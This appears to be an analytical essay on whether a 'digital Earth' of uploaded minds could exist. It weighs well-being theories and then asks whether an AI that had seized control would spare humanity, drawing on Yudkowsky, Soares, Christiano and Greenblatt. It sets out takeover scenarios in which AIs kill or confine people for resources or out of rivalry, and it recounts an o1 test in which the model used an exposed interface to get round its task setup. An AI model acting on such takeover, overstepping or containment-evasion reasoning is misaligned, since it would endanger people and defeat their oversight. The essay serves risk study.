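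Digital minds could achieve high well-being with the fewest resources if preference theories are right that well-being consists in getting what you want. Engineers could create a mind that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist, and it would be satisfied immediately. Some philosophers exclude such pointless desires, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that virtual reality could also satisfy desires for love, knowledge and achievement with few resources. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, argues that if getting what you want is good for you, there are good reasons to think that some beings that aren't conscious can still have well-being.

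Giving minds stronger preferences is less promising. Standard decision theory compares desires within one mind but provides no common scale between minds. Giving every mind equal weight would count a thermostat as much as a person.

Objective-list theories count things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement as good in themselves. Digital people could learn more, keep more friends for longer, and complete projects too elaborate for anyone today. A brain that never aged would be enough for some of this. Shulman and Bostrom also imagine minds that are morally faultless from the start, though people with human motives could hardly match them.

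### How much human minds could have

A planet of blissful machines whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist would contain no human lives. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that radically changing how much pleasure a person feels could destroy their identity. If an uploaded woman suddenly lost her boredom, her grief and most of her desires, the contented mind that remained might not be her. New digital people would have no earlier self to lose, but the less their minds resembled ours, the less sense it would make to count them as humans.

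Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most well-being per unit of resources. Vast numbers of tiny minds would be best if well-being grew more slowly than resource use as minds got larger, and a few giant minds would be best if it grew faster. Engineers might save some power within a human mind by simplifying its vision, since blind people are no less aware than anyone else, but few people would choose that for themselves.

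Biological people could also live much better. Shulman and Bostrom expect advanced technology to greatly improve the balance of pleasure and pain in human brains, though brain surgery or drugs might cost more than editing software. Suppose digital lives were five times as good as present ones and medicine made biological lives four times as good. With a digital multiplier of 770, the digital Earth's advantage in total well-being would be:

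770 × 5 ÷ 4 ≈ 960

If medicine made no progress, the figure would be 3,850. But as with farming, it would be inconsistent to assume advanced technology for the computers and not for the people.

Caviola and Saad asked their experts what share of digital well-being would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5 percent, and the most common was zero. Some experts doubted that well-being rises in proportion to computing power, and others saw little commercial reason to build such minds. Ten years is a short time, so the answers are weak evidence of what mature technology could achieve.

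### Whether super-beneficiaries should get everything

If some minds benefit far more from resources than others, maximizing well-being seems to require giving those minds all the resources. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing the human with the ten raises both total and average well-being. It is also an improvement under theories that give extra weight to the worst off, because all ten are better off than the human was. If this exchange is repeated, eventually no humans are left.

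Hong blocks this conclusion by giving extra weight to worse-off groups. One version takes the square root of each group's total well-being and adds the results. If super-beneficiaries get R times as much well-being from each unit of resources, and humans receive a share x, the best division maximizes:

√x + √(R × (1 − x)), which gives x = 1 ÷ (1 + R)

Humans get about 0.1 percent if R = 1,000, and 3.8 percent if R = 25, the smallest digital multiplier calculated for equal power. If Hong uses logarithms instead of square roots, humans get about half, whatever R is.

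This reply works only if people are grouped the right way. If digital and biological humans form one group, maximizing that group's total well-being could still mean replacing every body with software. Hong suggests separating groups when membership explains large differences in well-being, which would protect biological people if digital ones lived far better. But Hong offers no complete theory of which groups count.

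Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans receive 0.01 percent. They think this might be at least 90 percent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) objects that this would leave humanity in a "terrarium", and that utilitarians forced to choose between AIs and humans would almost certainly choose the AIs.

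The compromise also works much less well on one planet. If 11 billion biological people received 0.01 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, each would have:

1.2 × 10^17 × 0.0001 ÷ (1.1 × 10^10) ≈ 1,100 watts

That is only about half the sunlight that crops, timber and pasture now absorb for that many people. Hong's 0.1 percent would provide about 11,000 watts per person. A tiny share of a galaxy could make everyone rich, but biological people on a shared Earth would need a larger percentage of it.

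### Lives that could be worse

The qualities that make good digital lives cheap would make bad ones cheap too. If 1 percent of the 85 trillion minds that Earth could power with 1 kelvin of warming were miserable, 850 billion people would be suffering, about 77 times a biological population of 11 billion. If each miserable life were 100 times as bad as an ordinary digital life was good, the suffering would outweigh everyone else's happiness:

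0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Bad lives might even be easier to create than good ones. Knutsson points out that even if pleasure and pain took the same amount of energy, hardware for pain could be cheaper to design and build. The Center for Reducing Suffering warns that intense pain has been a useful motivator throughout evolution, so competition between digital minds could preserve it. Competition could also drive their wages down to the cost of running them and lead owners to delete anyone who became unprofitable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying young may be a greater loss for someone who could have lived for thousands of years. If death is bad in itself, frequent deletion is also worse because it means more deaths per year of life.

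The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed were divided about whether digital lives would be good overall. About 20 percent expected more suffering than well-being ten years after the first digital mind, though the median answer was slightly positive. The pessimists feared people would treat digital minds as tools and that training might be painful. The optimists thought happy minds would work better and that digital minds could edit out their own distress. The question covered all digital minds, on the assumption that the first would be an AI system produced by machine learning, so the answers don't separate digital humans from the rest. An uploaded person could at least report pain in words other people already understood.

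### What quality changes

A digital Earth has M × Q times as much well-being as a biological one, where M is the digital multiplier and Q is the average quality of a digital life relative to a biological life with the medicine then available. Making lives ten times as good would add as much well-being as running ten times as many minds, without using more power. But settlers around other stars could make the same improvements, so Q cancels out of Earth's share, as M does.

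The exception would be a kind of well-being that grew faster than a mind's power use. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much power as Earth intercepts. If well-being were proportional to power^1.1 (an assumed exponent), one giant mind using all the Sun's output would get (2.2 × 10^9)^0.1 ≈ 9 times as much well-being per watt as one using only Earth's sunlight. Human-sized minds would have no such advantage in space. If a world's value depended on average rather than total well-being, a digital Earth could be worth as much as a settled universe.

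## Whether an AI custodian would permit it

A digital Earth could exist only if the AI custodian permitted it. The custodian would have to leave some resources for humans, accept people who lived as software, and let them turn enough of the planet into computers to run trillions of minds. An AI might keep humanity alive but forbid it to become digital or to grow.

Most of the debate so far has been about whether humanity would survive. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligent AI would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but much less on whether it would wipe out humanity.

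### Whether an AI would spare anything

Some people expect a superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone because the rest of the Solar System is so much larger. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10^-10 of its power by leaving a gap for Earth's light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune is:

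$170 billion × 4.54 × 10^-10 ≈ $77

Bernard Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but that gives him no reason to hand it to a stranger. He would spend it on something he wanted, and we can't infer what he wants from how rich he is. Similarly, an AI that didn't care about humans would always have some other use for the sunlight, so it wouldn't let any through for Earth.

Humans probably couldn't buy the sunlight either. Economic theory shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dog buns for hot dogs saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the less productive one five hours in 50. But the theory assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that humans could use Earth's sunlight to produce anything an AI would value more than the sunlight itself. Horses could still pull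 carts after people had cars, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a web page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI seeking varied advice could build AI minds that differ from one another more than humans do and use less energy.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would not have to choose between Earth's resources and the Sun's, because it could take both. It could even burn the biosphere to get a faster start. He recalls, without rechecking the figure, that the living matter on a square metre holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. If burning it all brought the AI's expansion forward by ten days, the AI would reach only about a tenth of a galaxy more, at the rate of loss Ord calculates.

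Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the argument should start from such numbers. He guesses that killing humans would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. Most of the cost of sparing them is delay, because very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate and the AI would have to slow down. Christiano expects a delay closer to a month than a year. If the reachable universe shrinks by one part in 5 billion each year, the AI would lose:

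One month: 1 ÷ 12 ÷ (5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^-11

One year: 1 ÷ (5 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^-10

Both are within Christiano's range. Earth's sunlight is 5 × 10^-30 of the starlight within reach, so losing the month would matter far more to an AI that planned to settle the universe than losing that sunlight. Yudkowsky's fraction is larger because he compares Earth's sunlight with the light of a single star.

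Supporting human minds would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for doing so could be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend much more than that on fictional characters, or on gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AIs to have similarly messy preferences. Even so, he thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people.

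In *Transcript*, a record of a question session after a podcast interview, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care only a very tiny amount to spare us. But he and Soares doubt that it would care at all, or in a way that helped us. Soares thinks that making a highly capable AI care even slightly is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good aims.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* distinguishes between giving human values a low weight and having only some of them. An AI with a complete set of human values, however weak, might give people a small but good future, whereas one that valued everything good except novelty might repeat the same perfect day for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect preferences to interfere with one another. People who wanted to preserve nature might still redesign parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve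 humans might likewise redesign us to suit itself. It could avoid many of these mistakes by asking people what they wanted. But it would have to care about the answer, and they think this is hard to achieve and that developers in a hurry are unlikely to manage it.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2025 notes on the subject, offers probabilities that are personal guesses. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at 85 percent, and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at 20 percent:

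0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

A small motive might fail because the AI was impatient, several AIs were racing one another, or it never got round to such a minor task. His estimate of about a 25 percent chance of extinction combines 15 percent from industrial growth, 4 percent from an AI that actively wants people dead or drastically altered, and 5 percent from the takeover itself. The figure for industrial growth is lower than the 30 percent chance that small motives are missing or fail, partly because growth could kill most people without killing everyone, and partly because an AI might not want to grow so fast.

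The reader who thought Greenblatt far too hopeful gave only about a 1 percent chance that training would make the AI care about people. This reader argued that developers skilled enough to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. Most of the reader's remaining hope was that aliens might one day reward the AI for having kept humans. Greenblatt also counts on possible rewards like this, including "acausal trade", in which an AI treats humans well because it reasons that distant minds it can't contact would do something for it in return.

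Nesov thinks AIs could develop some concern for humans without much skill on our part, because they learn from human writing. Most people wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and required almost no resources, and an AI might pick up the same attitude. He also sees no reason for a superintelligent AI to treat people as farmers treat animals, because farm animals suffer when people want something from them, and the AI would need nothing from us. One reader objected that humans have let many species disappear, so learning from humans isn't reassuring. Another answered that humanity would survive if AIs devoted as large a share of their resources to humans as people devote to endangered species.

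Competition could override an AI's slight concern for humans. Christiano thinks humanity would most likely die after a takeover because of war between powerful AIs, in which a lead of a few days could decide the winner. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. That would be better for humanity in this respect, since an AI with no rivals could wait a month without risking defeat.

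### Why a stingy custodian might prefer uploads

An AI that cared only a little about people might want them to be digital, because uploads are the cheapest humans to keep. Greenblatt's costs can be turned into delays by assuming that each year of delay costs 2 × 10^-10 of the reachable universe:

| What the AI keeps | Share of its eventual resources | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's environment | Probably less than a billionth | Less than 5 years |
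| Human bodies, perhaps in shelters | Less than for the environment | Shorter |
| Uploads only | About a trillionth, perhaps less | About 44 hours |

The difference in power is much smaller. Yudkowsky notes that 8 billion bodies at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts. Uploads at 20 watts each would need:

8 × 10^9 × 20 = 1.6 × 10^11 watts, or 160 gigawatts

That is a fivefold reduction, while Greenblatt's estimates of what an AI would give up to preserve the environment and to keep uploads differ about a thousandfold. Most of the difference probably comes from delay, since an AI that kept only uploads wouldn't have to slow its growth to protect air, oceans or farms. It might not even delay its growth to build computers for them. Nesov suggests that an AI might give up the least by scanning everyone, then running the uploads or rebuilding their bodies when that became convenient.

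A custodian that gives humanity few resources is therefore more likely to force people to become digital than to forbid it. But the AI might never run the scans, and a scan that never ran would add no subjective life-years. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps people as a historical record and occasionally runs a few emulations under controlled conditions. It might also sell copies to aliens, who would run them for their own purposes. Nesov describes a possibility that would take even fewer resources, in which an AI lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as the first generation of adults.

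Whether Greenblatt counts an upload as a survivor depends on consent. His definition of "death" also includes changes made without informed consent that a person would consider as bad as dying, or that would turn them into somebody very different. Even a perfect copy doesn't count as survival if the person would object on reflection. They might object to what happens afterwards, so accurately copying a woman into a simulation she hated could count as a death.

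This standard leaves a lot to the AI's judgement. It could upload people without asking and say they would have agreed if they had thought about it. Asking first wouldn't make their consent free if the only alternative were to stay on a planet whose oceans were about to boil.

Leaving objectors in their bodies would take little energy. If all 8 billion people refused, and crops and pasture absorbed 2,000 watts of sunlight for each of them, they would need:

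8 × 10^9 × 2,000 = 1.6 × 10^13 watts

That is about 0.013 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. An AI could easily honour every refusal if it were willing to delay its growth, but otherwise it might honour none.

An AI could also create beings that only resembled humans, so a planet could run trillions of minds without preserving anyone. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's figures expects that an AI with traces of human-friendly training would nearly always run crude simulations of people praising its work all day. Soares doesn't count an improved imitation of humanity as survival.

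### What different motives would allow on Earth

If the custodian let people keep Earth and its sunlight, it would give up no further resources by letting them use both to run digital minds. Whether it permitted this would depend on why it had spared people.

It might care only about people who were already alive. The same reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each living human it kills. It gains 10 units if it gives a star to humans and 1,000 if it keeps the star. To avoid killing 8 billion people, it would give up as many as:

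8 × 10^9 ÷ 1,000 = 8 million stars

But the AI would never give people a star they could survive without, because doing so would leave it 990 units worse off. It would protect everyone alive but have no reason to want more people. It might even oppose population growth, since it would have to avoid killing the new people too. If it held humanity at 8 billion uploads, they would need only 160 gigawatts, about a ten-thousandth of the power needed to run 85 trillion minds, which would warm Earth by 1 kelvin.

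A custodian that respected people's choices would be more promising. One reader of Soares's essay expects AIs trained on human culture to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. In this reader's view, such AIs wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but would leave existing humans alone, as they would octopus people. An AI like this could permit trillions of extra lives without valuing them, as long as it regarded having children, copying oneself and building computers as humanity's own business.

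Much would depend on where the AI custodian drew the boundary. A boundary around the whole Earth would let people do as they liked with the planet. A boundary around each living person would protect their bodies and minds, but the AI could still claim the land. The reader thinks humanity might get only a virtual world in a tiny corner, with no prospect of growing.

Respecting people's choices can also harm a digital population. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants any wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. They also imagine one that governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. People in the 2020s had hardly begun to consider the rights of digital people, so a custodian that froze their views might ban digital people forever or never protect them.

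An AI might instead care about Earth as a living planet. It could still allow a large digital population, because solar panels on 1 percent of the surface could run 8.5 trillion minds without much harm to the biosphere. But if it wanted to keep Earth exactly as it was, it might forbid even one new solar farm. It also might not care especially about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI that values all living things nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

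Nesov has a different arrangement in mind, in which humanity receives a share of computing and the hardware need not be on Earth. People's minds might run throughout the reachable universe, alongside everything else the AIs were doing. Nobody would have to convert a planet, and even a tiny share could be worth far more than one. A trillionth of the starlight in Ord's affectable universe is:

4 × 10^46 × 10^-12 = 4 × 10^34 watts

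That is more than 10^17 times the sunlight Earth intercepts. Even Soares doesn't rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid turned into a computer, though he hasn't tried to estimate how likely that is.

Greenblatt thinks keeping people as uploads would also take roughly a trillionth of an AI's resources. But an AI might use that much once to save lives without giving humans a trillionth of everything it later acquired. For example, the AI that would sacrifice 8 million stars to avoid killing people would never give them one to enjoy.

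A custodian that could give away galaxies but confines people to one planet probably doesn't value additional human lives very much, which is a bad sign for a digital Earth. It may care only about the people already there, or about the planet. The main exception is an AI that lets humans keep what they already had and use it however they choose.

### Reasons to refuse, and possible safeguards

If humans built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might threaten the AI in charge. Soares gives this as a reason for an AI to kill people even if it had no use for their resources. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt, since they would try to get around the surveillance. According to ForkLog, Yudkowsky raised the same danger on the *Hard Fork* podcast.

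Soares was writing about humanity as it is now, and a digital Earth would be more dangerous. If one in a million of its 85 trillion people worked on AI, it would have 85 million AI researchers. They would already have the equipment, because a digital Earth using 1.7 × 10^15 watts would have about 80 million times the power supply of the supercomputer Frontier. A custodian might tolerate farms and towns but not computers on that scale.

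Close monitoring is one possible safeguard. A reader of Soares's essay argued that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human, at a cost that was not large compared with the energy a human body uses. The same AIs could maintain people's homes and surroundings. Digital people use less energy than bodies, so guards would be relatively more expensive. If each person had three guards, and each guard used as much power as a person, the population would fall to:

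85 trillion ÷ 4 ≈ 21 trillion

That would still be nearly 2,000 times a biological population of 11 billion. The custodian might need fewer guards for people running as software than for people with bodies, because it could inspect a program's memory directly, but this would leave people very little privacy.

The custodian could also limit how much computing humans controlled. An AI with the rest of the Sun's output would have about 2.2 billion times as much power as a rival that seized all of Earth's sunlight. Nesov expects superintelligence to reach the limits of technology long before it finishes settling the universe. Once it reached those limits, a newcomer couldn't use better technology to make up for having less power, though it might still do damage nearby. The custodian would be most vulnerable soon after the takeover, while it still depended on equipment on Earth, so it might ban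 a digital Earth at first and allow one later. Waiting 1,000 years would use up only 0.1 percent of a million-year future.

Nesov suggests that the AI could run people's minds on its own hardware and give them no direct access to the physical world. He stresses that this wouldn't require the AI to alter anyone's thoughts. People could design a rival superintelligence, or even run a small one, but it would be confined to the same computers as they were.

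Such confinement would have to work for as long as people lived there. Yudkowsky describes a test in which OpenAI asked o1, an early reasoning model, to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text. The program had failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy that printed the text. OpenAI relied on other barriers for security, and those held. A custodian would presumably build much better barriers, but trillions of ingenious people would have a very long time to look for mistakes.

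Leaving people alone inside the machine would also be risky for them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that puts digitized humans into a simulated world and then ignores them. The first people to master the simulation could rule as dictators until the stars died out. A custodian that hosted digital people would need to give them laws that nobody could rewrite, or let them write their own and step in when someone tried to seize control.

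The AI might want Earth's matter for itself. Christiano suggests that it could care about turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Earth is a negligible fraction of all the matter within reach, but Nesov points out that an AI can gather only a limited amount around one star and that signals between stars are slow. Matter near the Sun would therefore be scarce for an AI that wanted to think quickly in one place. Earth has about 0.2 percent of the mass of the Sun's planets, and an AI willing to give up a billionth of its eventual resources for humanity might not give up 0.2 percent of the matter most useful to it. It might let people cover deserts with solar panels but object if they dug up the planet's interior to build reversible computers. It could also take the whole planet and give them equivalent computers elsewhere, though anyone attached to Earth would lose it.

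A custodian that cared about welfare might forbid new minds because that is the simplest way to make sure that none of them suffers. Nesov's comparison with farm animals answers part of this worry, because an AI that had no use for human labour would have no reason to exploit it. People might still mistreat one another, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that satisfied all our desires would also satisfy those for spite and vengeance. A custodian would have to look inside private simulations to prevent cruelty there, and an AI that respected people's choices might be reluctant to do so.

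The custodian could reduce the risk by letting the population grow slowly. Four tenfold increases would take the population from 8 billion to 80 trillion. After each one, the custodian could check how people were faring and whether any wanted to stop existing, and allow the next only if the results were good.

### What evidence would bear on each step

The behaviour of current AI models is weak evidence about a future custodian. Researchers can ask a model how it would weigh human lives or freedom against other goods. If models trained on human writing regularly chose to protect people even when this set back their own goals, that would modestly support Nesov and Christiano. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, because it may have other reasons to behave well. It also has far fewer options than a superintelligence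 that could reshape the world. They also doubt that an early AI's good values would survive once it began to examine and modify itself.

Ordinary tests would also struggle to detect concern as slight as Greenblatt and Christiano have in mind. Suppose a model put people ahead of its own aims in one choice out of a billion. The chance of seeing this even once in a million choices would be about:

10^6 ÷ 10^9 = 0.1 percent

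Researchers could learn more by giving a model a demanding task and letting it protect a bystander by giving up a millionth of its score, while making sure it didn't know that anyone was watching. Frequent refusals would be strong evidence against Christiano's view, but frequent acceptance would be weaker evidence for it, because the model might only have learned what its developers liked.

Finding out whether slight concern lasts would be more informative. Researchers could train a model to care weakly about some group, then train it hard on unrelated tasks and see whether the concern survived, vanished or turned into something strange. They could also test whether competing AIs can make agreements and keep them. If they can't, a race between AIs might kill people whom all of them would have preferred to save.

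For uploading, the most useful evidence would come from cases in which a model had the power to override someone's refusal, such as when it believed a medical treatment would help a patient who didn't want it. A model that often overrode refusals would be a poor guardian of people who refused to be scanned. Better scanning technology would also matter, because a fast scan that left the brain unharmed would let an AI store copies of everyone without killing anyone, and people could decide later whether they wanted the copies to run.

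Whether an AI custodian would let a digital population grow depends partly on whether it cared about people who didn't exist yet. Researchers could test this by offering models a choice between a stable population and a growing one, where neither option would disadvantage the model or anyone already alive. They could also test how reliably strong AI systems can contain weaker ones that are trying to escape. If containment often failed even when the stronger systems were far more capable, a custodian would have good reason to keep humanity small, even if it cared about people.
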